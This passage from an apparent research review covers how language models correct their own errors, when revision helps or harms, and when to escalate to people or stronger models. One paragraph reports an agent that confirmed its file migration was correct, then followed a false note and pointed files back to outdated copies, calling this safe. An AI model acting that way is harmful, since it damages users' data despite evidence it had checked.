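Reasoning training largely removes Tsui's blind spot. Qwen3 14B overcame 84% of the planted errors with a reasoning phase and 12% without one. Adding "Wait" without the reasoning phase raised the figure to 87%. So for errors of this kind, reasoning training seems mainly to trigger self-correction. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 itself explicitly rejected the planted claim in all 57 trials, wherever it appeared.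 Qwen3 30B rejected it in 53% of cases when it appeared only in the model's own thoughts and in 83% when a copy appeared in memory.

In ordinary use, reasoning models seldom change their answers. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models on mathematics problems and marked every point where a possible answer appeared. More than 90% of the passages between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) gives an even lower estimate for the checks DeepSeek-R1 makes after answering, which fixed five failed answers, all by changing the format.

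These counts leave out mistakes that a model corrects before it first states an answer, and much of the useful correction may happen then. Kang and colleagues also trained two models on traces cut off after one to six answers. With the total amount of training text held equal, models trained on traces with six answers were about 4 percentage points more accurate than models trained on traces with one. Nearly all of that gain (3.75 points) came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from correcting wrong answers later.

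Asking for a separate review now works better than it did in 2023, at least on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models by having them answer, review and revise without outside feedback. The biggest gains came on logic puzzles in which each variable must be set to true or false so that a whole formula is true. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, while at most 2.1% of all answers changed from right to wrong. On other tasks, up to 13% did. Among a set of difficult reasoning tasks, gains tended to be larger on those that two other models had rated as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

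This agrees with the exceptions in the 2024 survey. But the study does not compare revision with other uses of the same computing time, such as a majority vote, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from access to the earlier answer and how much from the extra computing time.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

In Li's experiment, the most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems and repaired 17% of its errors, while the other two models solved 66–70% and repaired 27–29%. Li explains this with the error-depth hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors that come from a misread question or a wrong plan and are seldom fixed by a review. Under this hypothesis, weaker models make more arithmetic slips, which are easy to fix.

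The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek's 17% is five repairs out of 30, and its 95% interval of 6–35% overlaps the intervals for the other two models. A standard test comparing DeepSeek with the other two combined gives a *p*-value of about 0.2. The comparison covers only three models, and two of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026.

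The gap is much clearer after up to three rounds of review, when DeepSeek had repaired 20% of its errors, Claude 61% and GPT-3.5 68%. But these figures use the best result across the rounds, and a user without an answer key would not know when to stop.

The link between error type and correction is even weaker. The models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's reported shares (44%, 33% and 22%) cannot come from 30 errors, though they would fit four, three and two out of nine. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 37% of Claude's, so GPT-3.5 should have had the advantage if slips were easier to fix, but Claude corrected slightly more.

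The results of Stav and colleagues let us check newer models. The table shows the accuracy of each model's first answers and the share of its wrong answers that were corrected on revision. The reasoning questions are those without multiple-choice options.

| Model | Logic puzzles, first answer | Errors repaired | Reasoning questions, first answer | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 17% | 15% |
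| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 58% | 38% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 29% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97% | 100% | 81% | 9% |

On the logic puzzles, stronger models tended to repair more of their errors, the opposite of what Li found. Gemini 3 Pro repaired all of its errors, but it had missed only 3% of the puzzles. On the reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro repaired the smallest share, as the hypothesis predicts, but among the other four models, the two most accurate repaired the most. How easily a model can check its answer seems to matter at least as much as how strong the model is.

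When stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors, it may simply be because the problems they get wrong are harder. On any fixed test, a strong model fails mainly on the hardest problems, while a weak model also fails on many easy ones that a second attempt can solve. The strong model's errors would then be harder to fix even if it reasons no differently from the weak one. Researchers could test this by comparing repair rates on problems that both models got wrong.

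### Corrections that never appear in the reasoning

Most of these studies measure correction by what a model writes or whether its answer changes. Phan and colleagues planted an arithmetic mistake at the start of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and graded the conclusion of the reasoning separately from the final answer. They found that the reasoning can keep the error to the end even when the final answer is correct.

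In one example, the planted mistake was 3 + 4 = 6. The reasoning ended with $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. The numbers fit the problem about Janet's ducks, in which subtracting 7 eggs from 16 leaves 9 to sell at $2 each, for $18. Subtracting 6 by mistake leaves 10, which gives $20.

Three models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, recovered silently from a planted error in 55–78% of GSM8K problems, meaning they recovered without visibly correcting it. They visibly corrected the error in under 6%. On harder mathematics problems, they recovered silently in 41–59% of cases. Qwen3 4B, by contrast, corrected the error in its reasoning in 42.7% of the GSM8K problems and recovered silently in another 20.1%.

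The pattern persisted on newly written problems, so the models had not just memorised the answers. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, leaving only the flawed reasoning, and when they made the answer begin with a phrase that referred back to that reasoning. But none of this proves that the models detect the error. They usually write out a short solution after their reasoning, and a model that redoes the sum there may get 3 + 4 right without detecting its earlier mistake.

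Phan and colleagues use a steering experiment to argue that models detect the errors they silently recover from. They subtracted the average hidden state during ordinary right answers from the average during silent recoveries, and added the resulting vector to the model's computation. Qwen3 4B's accuracy on problems with planted errors rose from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to just above 50%. Adding the vector also made the models about 5 percentage points better at finding faulty steps in other solutions. So the vector is related to checking, but it may make a model more inclined to look for errors in general rather than represent the detection of a particular error.

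Models rarely recover silently from their own errors. When a model's reasoning on a GSM8K problem reached a wrong conclusion without a planted error, its final answer was still right in 5–11% of cases, depending on the model. Tsui used a different method and found a similar range for real errors, 4.3–10.8%. Planted slips in simple arithmetic are probably much easier to correct than most of the errors these models make themselves.

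Even so, the experiment undermines visible correction as a measure of correctability. The three R1-trained models visibly corrected fewer than 6% of the planted errors in their reasoning, but they overcame more than half. Visible signs can also mislead in the other direction, since the reflections that Kang and colleagues counted look like careful checking but rarely change a wrong answer. Whether a model says a claim is wrong also depends on where the claim appears. The models that Chen and colleagues tested rejected a claim far more often when it appeared under another label, but they didn't get many more answers right. Counting right answers across rollouts, as Subhnil and colleagues did, avoids these problems because the count doesn't depend on whether the model mentions a mistake.

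## Deciding when to revise an answer

A system can have a model revise all of its answers, none of them, or only the doubtful ones. Even when the model revises only doubtful answers, it can spoil some that were right and may fail to correct some that were wrong. The decision to revise an answer therefore depends on both how likely the answer is to be wrong and what revision would do to it.

### Repairs and spoiled answers

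Revision can leave a right answer right, spoil it, repair a wrong answer, or leave it wrong. Only repairs and spoiled answers change accuracy. The recovery rate *R* is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate *H* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a share *A* of the first answers is right, revision repairs a fraction *R* of the remaining 1 − *A* and spoils a fraction *H* of *A*. The change in accuracy is therefore

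$$\Delta = (1 - A)\,R - A\,H$$

Suppose a model gets 95% of its first answers right and revision corrects 40% of its errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and revision corrects 20 of them. Revision lowers accuracy if it also makes more than 20 (about 2.1%) of the 950 right answers wrong. The table shows how this limit changes with first-answer accuracy if revision still corrects 40% of errors.

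| Accuracy of first answers | Repairs per 1,000 answers | Harm rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 40% |
| 75% | 100 | 13.3% |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% |

These limits hold when spoiling a correct answer does as much harm as repairing a wrong one does good. If spoiling an answer does twice as much harm, the limits halve. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that at 95% accuracy, no recovery rate can make up for a harm rate above 1 in 19, because there aren't enough errors to repair.

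Published results often give only the accuracy before and after revision, which doesn't show how often revision repairs wrong answers or spoils right ones. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems in 2023, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. As Reitich works out, the review must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers, but could have repaired anywhere from none to all nine of the wrong ones. When the researchers used the answer key to leave right answers alone, the total rose to 195, so revision must have repaired four wrong answers.

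The same reasoning applies to a single answer. If it has a probability *p* of being right, and revision would repair it with probability *r* if it is wrong and spoil it with probability *h* if it is right, then revising pays when

$$(1 - p)\,r > p\,h$$

Whether to revise an answer depends on *r* and *h* as well as *p*, and *r* and *h* differ between answers. If *r* were always 40% and *h* always 5%, a system with a good estimate of *p* could decide from that alone, revising any answer with less than an 89% chance of being right. But take two answers that each have a 50% chance of being right. Revision raises that chance to 75% if *r* is 60% and *h* is 10%, and lowers it to 37.5% if *r* is 5% and *h* is 30%. To tell such answers apart, a system would have to predict which revisions will succeed, and the probe on Gemma 3 27B did so with an AUROC of only 0.614.

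### Twenty-nine models on three tasks

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates for 29 open models that revised their answers without outside feedback. The tasks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K, and Corr2Cause, where a model judges whether statements about correlations support a causal claim. Not every model did every task, so there were 82 model-task pairs. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

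| Model and task | First answers right | Repaired | Spoiled | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 | 40 | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |

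The two Llama models had the same recovery rate, and the smaller one had more than three times the harm rate, yet only the smaller one became more accurate after revision. Llama 3.1 70B started with 2,921 right answers that revision could make wrong and only 349 wrong ones that it could correct. Llama 3.1 8B started with only 230 right answers, so revision would have raised its accuracy even if it had made all of them wrong.

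A first score of 17.4% is suspiciously low, though. In one of Reitich's experiments, the related Llama 3.2 got 71.8% of the same test problems right with its first answer. The first attempts in Zhang's audit probably left the model too little room to reason, or ended in a format that the marking software couldn't read. If so, some of the 381 repairs may come from giving the model a fairer second attempt, a problem that Kamoi and colleagues had already found in earlier studies of self-correction.

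The rates also depend on how a system asks for the revision. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and instructions that pushed the model to switch its answer added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Adding information to the prompt can also raise or lower the rates at which a model repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading the other model's solution. Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Llama repaired 32 of 81 and spoiled 114 of 419, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. In a programming test, Llama revised 357 programs that already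 worked and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material written by Mistral, Llama broke 100.

### Choosing which answers to revise

When revision repairs many answers and spoils many others, a system could gain by revising only some of them. A gate is a rule or classifier for choosing which answers to revise. Zhang trained gates on information available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence, the answer's length and format, and whether the written answer matches the model's most probable answer. A useful gate has to do better than both keeping every answer and revising every answer. If researchers compare it only with keeping every answer, they may credit the gate with gains that come from revision itself.

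| Model and task | Keep every answer | Revise every answer | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate made a harmful revision procedure useful for Qwen2.5 7B, but for Qwen3-Coder it left accuracy unchanged and missed a gain of nearly 28 points. Across the audit, gates beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 cases on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Many of these wins were by less than a point.

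Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show which settings produced each result, or whether every gate was tested only on questions not used to build it. Three results are also inconsistent, because the gate is recorded as revising every answer but its accuracy differs from that of revising every answer. Zhang could recheck the paired first and revised answers for only two of the 82 combinations, both on GSM8K. The reported gain for Qwen2.5 7B may therefore be too high. Testing a gate on its own training questions would normally make it look better, so such testing doesn't easily explain the forfeited gains.

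### A gate that finds errors but doesn't fix them

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, built a gate from hidden states. They had models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters solve mathematics problems, and interrupted them as follows:

1. Partway through a solution, the model writes several questions about its own reasoning.
2. A probe reads the hidden states before and after each question and predicts how likely the attempt is to end with the right answer.
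3. If the lowest of these predictions is 0.6 or less, the system picks the question with the highest prediction. A "teacher", usually the same model, answers it.
4. The model rewrites the current step with the teacher's answer in view.

The probe predicted final correctness before the teacher answered, with a Brier score of 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.121 for the largest. Using hidden states from both before and after the question worked better than using either alone. The scores are hard to judge, because a constant forecast of 85% would score about 0.13 if 85% of attempts succeeded.

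The cases the gate selected are better evidence that it detects errors. Its most selective version, which also required a low score from a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps, intervened in 539 of 3,839 cases. A majority vote over five ordinary attempts had been wrong in 51% of these. When the researchers intervened in almost every case on one of the three test sets, the vote had been wrong in 21% of the cases where they intervened.

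The intervention hardly improved the answers. On average across the flagged cases in the published results, it raised the success rate by 7.4 percentage points where the majority vote had been wrong and lowered it by the same amount where the vote had been right. The two groups were almost equal in size, so the net gain was 0.2 points.

Part of the problem may be that a gate that selects answers showing signs of doubt also selects the correct answers that are easiest to spoil. When all five ordinary attempts had been right, intervening almost everywhere lowered the success rate by 2.8 points, while intervening only where the selective gate called for it lowered the rate by 13.8. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different mixes of problems. Some decline is also likely by chance, since a success rate that starts at 100% can only fall. Even so, the harm rate across all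 answers may greatly underestimate the rate among those a gate selects.

Better detection would have limited benefit. Even a perfect gate that flagged only the wrong cases would gain only about 7 points on them if the rate of repair stayed the same. In the wrong cases where the ordinary attempts agreed least, the model changed 136 of 168 final answers, usually to another wrong answer, and the success rate rose by only 5.6 points.

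This is expected if the second attempt has no new information to use. More generally, the 2026 paper *Reflection or Re-Generation?* finds that a model prompted to revise its own answer gets no new information and behaves much as if it were generating the answer again. Help from a stronger model isn't always enough either. When Luo and colleagues had the 14-billion-parameter model answer the smallest model's questions at fixed intervals, the results were worse than when the small model answered its own questions. With the more selective gate, the larger model helped slightly.

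### Where selective revision has worked

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had better results on a much narrower task in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They asked Gemma 2 2B to add two three-digit numbers and read its hidden state at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. Probes could predict both the first digit the model would write and the first digit of the true sum, each with about 90% accuracy. An error detector trained on the same sums was more than 90% accurate on a balanced test. It was also about 85% accurate on the individual steps of word problems that require only addition.

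The researchers then used the detector to choose which of 685 such steps the model should redo. It flagged 200, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. For each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo only that sum. The best messages corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and made none of the right ones wrong. Stronger wording corrected fewer and made one right step wrong.

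The recovery rate is low, but revision repaired 21 wrong steps and spoiled none of the 22 right steps that were flagged. It would have had to spoil 21 of the 22 to cancel the gain. So few right steps were flagged partly because the test set contained roughly as many wrong steps as right ones. If only 5% of steps were wrong and the detector otherwise worked equally well, it would flag more than twice as many right steps as wrong ones, and spoiling about 5% of those right steps would cancel the gain. Zero spoiled steps out of 22 can't rule out a rate that high. The result also covers only simple sums by small models. The follow-up message may work partly as a cue, as "Wait" did in Tsui's experiments on the blind spot.

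The most thorough test of a gate comes from question answering with retrieved documents. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B draft an answer from memory, then gave it five retrieved Wikipedia passages and let it revise the draft. They graded both the draft and the revision for about 135,000 training questions. They then trained a copy of the model to predict from the question, draft and passages whether revision would fix the draft, spoil it or make no difference.

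On 25,870 new questions, 47.4% of the drafts were right. Depending on how the system searched for passages, revision corrected 18–26% of the wrong drafts and made 6–7% of the right ones wrong. Revising every draft raised accuracy to between 53.7% and 57.8%, and the gate added another 1.1 to 1.3 points, which was 36–41% of what a perfect gate would have added. The gate let through nearly all the corrections, but also 38–46% of the harmful revisions. In one harmful revision, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as the second wife of Henry VIII and the top passage confirmed it, but the model switched to Anne of Cleves, whom the passage also mentioned.

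Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also tested whether knowing that a draft is doubtful is enough to decide when to revise it. A gate trained only to predict whether the draft was right gained 0.6 to 1.1 points over revising everything. Training on the effect of revision added another 0.2 to 0.7 points, but this difference was statistically clear for only one of the three search methods. Predicting whether the draft was right therefore produced most of the gain, but that gate could also check the draft against the passages. Using the confidence that the model stated from the question and draft alone gained less than 0.1 points. Hiding the passages from the gate trained on the effect of revision also removed most of its gain.

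Choosing between the draft and a new answer, which the model wrote from the passages without seeing the draft, worked better than choosing between the draft and a revision. The gain was about two points for Llama and, with most search methods, over four points for OLMo 3 7B. Llama's new answers were less accurate on average than its revisions, but they were right on more of the questions that the draft got wrong. Adding revision as a third option brought no significant gain. Writing a new answer can therefore be better even for an error that revision could correct.

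These successes differ from Luo and colleagues' failure in two ways. In the arithmetic experiment, 89% of the flagged steps were wrong, compared with 51% of the cases Luo and colleagues flagged, so a much smaller share were correct and could be spoiled by revision. In the retrieval experiment, the passages often supplied the missing fact, whereas a model that answers its own question usually adds no new information. The studies also differ in their models and tasks, so they can't show how much each difference matters.

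Some evidence from other tasks suggests that what a model does once revision is triggered also matters. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) interrupted a model's reasoning when its confidence dropped, then compared two ways of continuing. Prompting the model to reflect on the flaw rescued more attempts than going back a sentence and generating again. In programming, tests can supply evidence that the model lacks, but bad tests can flag working code as wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026) discards tests derived from reference programs that it rates as unreliable. This reduced needless corrections of working programs, and accuracy did not fall in the early rounds of revision.

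The timing of revision also affects accuracy. Diffusion language models fill in a text's positions in a flexible order and can change words they have already chosen. For one such model, *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) reports 19.0% accuracy on GSM8K without revision, 26.5% with revision available throughout, and 30.6% when the model could revise only after filling 90% of the positions. In a separate measurement, starting revision that late rather than earlier cut the number of changes by about half.

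### Confidence and harmful changes

A system might try to avoid changing right answers to wrong ones by leaving its confident answers alone. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested how well this could work with six open models on multiple-choice questions. When simply asked to double-check, the models changed 10.3% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 7.6% of their wrong answers. At these rates, double-checking lowers accuracy for any model that is right more than about 42% of the time.

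In the main experiment, the prompt repeated a wrong option before the second answer, without attributing it to anybody. Models then changed 66.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. A model's initial confidence only weakly predicted which right answers would become wrong, with a median AUROC of 0.62 across models and question sets. Even when initial confidence was above 0.99, more than half of the right answers became wrong.

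Comparing confidence before and after the change is unlikely to help much either. When a model changed a right answer to a wrong one, it gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, slightly more than it had given the right one. A rule that keeps the answer with the higher confidence would therefore accept many of the harmful changes.

Asking a model to think again doesn't reliably prevent bad changes while allowing good ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four models the answers of six simulated peers. The models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones when the peers disagreed with one another, and 62.9% when all six were wrong. Having six right peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. This may be partly because the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder.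 A final instruction to reflect made the models less willing to change their answers, whether or not the change would have been an improvement.

A newer agent can make the same mistake even after checking its work properly. In a case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol correctly moved six files to a new storage location and set up pointers to them. It then read notes with a false record that it had previously approved wrong pointers. The agent inspected both sets of files and confirmed that its copies were current and the old ones outdated, but it still redirected the pointers to the old files, calling this the safe choice. Better error detection would not have prevented this, because the agent had already established that its work was right.

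## Asking for help and handing over to a person

A model that revises its own answer has only its own knowledge to draw on, and some errors need outside help. Asking means getting a missing piece of information, such as which of two boxes the user wants, so that the assistant can finish the job itself. An assistant that can't solve a problem, or has no authority to make a payment, needs to escalate, which means handing the task or the decision to a person or a stronger system.

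Asking for help and handing over to a person call for different replies. An agent that can lift boxes but doesn't know which one to lift only needs to be told "the red one". No clarification helps a model that understands a problem but can't solve it. Requests for permission are a form of handing over, because the agent may know every relevant fact and still not be the one who should decide. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) illustrates the difference between requesting a fact and requesting a decision with the questions "Which of the two reports do you mean?" and "May I permanently delete this file?"

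### When handing over is worth its cost

An agent that escalates everything saves nobody any work, while one that never escalates acts on all its mistakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the point between these extremes from two costs. Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right, $c_w$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer and $c_e$ the cost of escalating, such as a person's time. Acting costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, and escalating costs $c_e$ whether or not the answer was right. Escalation is therefore cheaper when $c_e < (1-p)\,c_w$, which is the same as

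$$p < 1 - \frac{c_e}{c_w}$$

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the model should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. If an error is fifty times as bad, the threshold is 98%.

The rule needs a good estimate of *p*. If a model overestimates *p* by 10 percentage points, it will escalate only when the true value is below 65%, instead of the intended 75%.

It also assumes that whoever takes over is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption. If the helper is right with probability *q*, escalating costs $c_e + (1-q)\,c_w$, and the threshold becomes

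$$p < q - \frac{c_e}{c_w}$$

If the helper is right 90% of the time, the 75% threshold falls to 65%. A helper who is no more accurate than the model is not worth consulting, however easy it is to ask.

Both versions compare acting with handing over to a person, but neither includes retrying. Suppose the penalty is 4 for an error, 1 for handing over and 0.2 for a retry. The model's answer is 60% likely to be right, and a retry makes 5% of right answers wrong. If the retry corrects a share *r* of wrong answers, the final answer is right with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × *r*.

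| Action | Expected cost if a retry repairs 35% | Expected cost if a retry repairs 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the first answer | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Retry, then act | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Escalate | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model's confidence is 60% in both columns, but it should escalate in one and retry in the other. The two options cost the same when a retry repairs 57.5% of errors, so a system with these costs has to determine whether the chance that a retry repairs a given error is above or below 57.5%.

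The available signals are probably too weak for that. Even if the probe on Gemma 3 27B sorted revisions into halves that succeed 41% and 26% of the time, escalation would be the better choice for both halves. The probe would change the decision only if an escalation cost between about 1.26 and 1.50.

Asking the user can be compared with the other options in the same way. If asking adds 0.3 to the total and the reply raises the chance of a right answer to 95%, the total is 0.5, which is better than every option in the table. If the user has nothing to add, the total is 1.9, which is worse than acting straight away.

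### The thresholds that models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or whether a lender would approve a loan, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. Each prompt included an accuracy signal, a sentence stating how often a simple rule was right in cases of this kind. The researchers fitted a straight line to the escalation rates to find the stated accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio at which this implicit threshold would be optimal.

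| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error relative to an escalation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The prompt mentioned no costs, so no threshold below 100% is wrong in itself. The spread is still a problem when one model replaces another, because the new model may escalate far more or far less on the same work. Neither size nor family predicts the threshold. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. The threshold is a rough summary, because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

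The researchers also removed the accuracy signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models' average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate (80%) was close to its actual accuracy (78%) only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on judging whether comments were toxic. The method assumes that a model escalates as often without the signal as it would if the signal stated the model's own estimate, which may not hold.

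Stating the penalties for errors and escalations helped, but mostly when combined with reasoning. The next table shows the share of decisions that followed the rule when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for an escalation.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs added | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
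| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on written-out calculations that take the accuracy from the signal, work out the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then decided correctly 98–100% of the time, including on film preferences, which the fine-tuning data did not include.

But when the researchers removed the accuracy signal from the hotel and loan tasks, the trained model made up an accuracy, typically 75–85%, and applied the same arithmetic to it. It was still right in about 84% of cases, because at extreme cost ratios almost any estimate leads to the same decision. At a ratio of four, where the estimate matters, it was right in only 48–68%. The training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate its own chance of being right, which is harder and which a model working alone has to do.

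### Handing over to a stronger model

The helper can also be a larger model. In many systems, a small, cheap model does most of the work and passes difficult cases to a larger one. Shaikh tested this on 257 short programming tasks, using the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. While the small model wrote each program, a predictor used the model's token probabilities to estimate how likely the program was to pass its tests. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the system stopped the small model and gave the task to the large one.

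At one threshold, the system handed 37% of the tasks to the large model, on average 29% of the way through the small model's attempt. It solved 74.7% of all tasks, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone. Letting the small model finish before deciding gave about the same accuracy but used 44% more tokens. This comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although each token from the large model takes nearly five times as much computation, so the actual saving in computation could be quite different.

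Stopping an attempt early to hand over also means relying on a weaker signal, because the predictor's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an attempt to 0.76 at the end.

The large model did worse on the tasks where the small model needed help. It solved 154 of the 160 tasks that the small model had solved (96%), but only 54 of the 97 that the small model had failed (56%). Its average success rate of 81% is therefore too high a value of *q* for a task the small model is about to fail. Suppose an error is 1.5 times as bad as an escalation, and the small model has no chance of solving the task. Under the rule, handing over is worthwhile if *q* is 81%, but not if it is 56%. The 43 tasks that both models failed need some other remedy, and a predictor of the small model's failure can't identify them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* proposes a measure, intervention advantage, that would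 avoid unhelpful handovers because it depends on how much the handover would change the outcome.

Confident errors cause a different problem. In a simulation, Shaikh gave 30% of the failing attempts the signals of successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system escalated 37% of cases instead of 47%, although no fewer attempts were failing. No threshold can correct this, because these failing attempts have the same signals as successful ones.

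An agent can also hand over a single step and keep the rest of the task. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) built a gate that estimates how likely the small model's next action is to fail. The gate lets the action run if the risk is low, allows one check or retry if the risk is moderate, and passes the step to a larger model if the risk is high. It requires more confidence for actions that change something, such as moving a meeting, than for actions that only read information.

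In 100 simulated office tasks, the small model alone completed 48% and the large model alone 82%. With the gate, which passed 30% of the steps to the large model, the system completed 69%. It completed 60% when the 30% were chosen at random, so more than half of the gain over the small model came from using the large model, regardless of which steps it handled. The gate's 9-point advantage over random choice has a 95% interval from −0.6 to 18.8, so it could be due to chance.

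### Errors that only a question can fix

When a user misstates a budget and nothing else in the text gives the true figure, a model can still notice that something is wrong and ask. Experiments by She and colleagues on planning problems suggest that models can learn to notice such errors. The errors they planted in the problem descriptions included 595 whose correction could not be determined from the text. After training on similar descriptions, Qwen3 32B located 94.7% of these errors and Qwen3 8B located 90.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had no such training and was only told to think step by step, located 46.7%.

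The tuned 32B model also supplied the correct value for 80.4% of these errors, which is surprising if the text doesn't determine the value. Its training descriptions contained errors planted in the same way, so it may have learned how the researchers planted them. Real users make other kinds of mistakes, and the tuned models would probably locate fewer of those. The figures also don't include how often a model flagged a correct statement as an error.

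For the separate decision of whether to ask about a doubtful statement, She and colleagues used GPT-5.5. It recognised 286 of the 323 descriptions that needed more information and 57 of the 91 that didn't. Compared with asking about every description, it avoided 94 rounds of questions, 37 of which were needed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong plan would do.

The agent's questions worked well in a test with a simulated user. The researchers had already marked which descriptions needed questions, and the agent could ask, finish or escalate, with a limit of five replies. In one case it used two replies to establish that a budget of $3,500 should have been $3,000. It fully corrected 90.7% of the descriptions for which the user had the missing facts, and it was supposed to hand the rest to a person.

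Acting on a reply can also damage what was already right, much as revision can. When the researchers removed the instructions to preserve the rest of the description, the agent still put 99.4% of the missing facts in place, but only 84% of the descriptions came out fully correct, compared with an average of 92.9% with those instructions. Results varied enough between runs that chance may explain part of the difference.

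In these tests a separate check told the agent that something was missing, but coding agents usually have to discover this while they work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed three to five pieces of information from each of 300 tasks, or made them unclear, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. One database task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining how short a quick stop is. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

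| Task and model | Solved with all information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Databases, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
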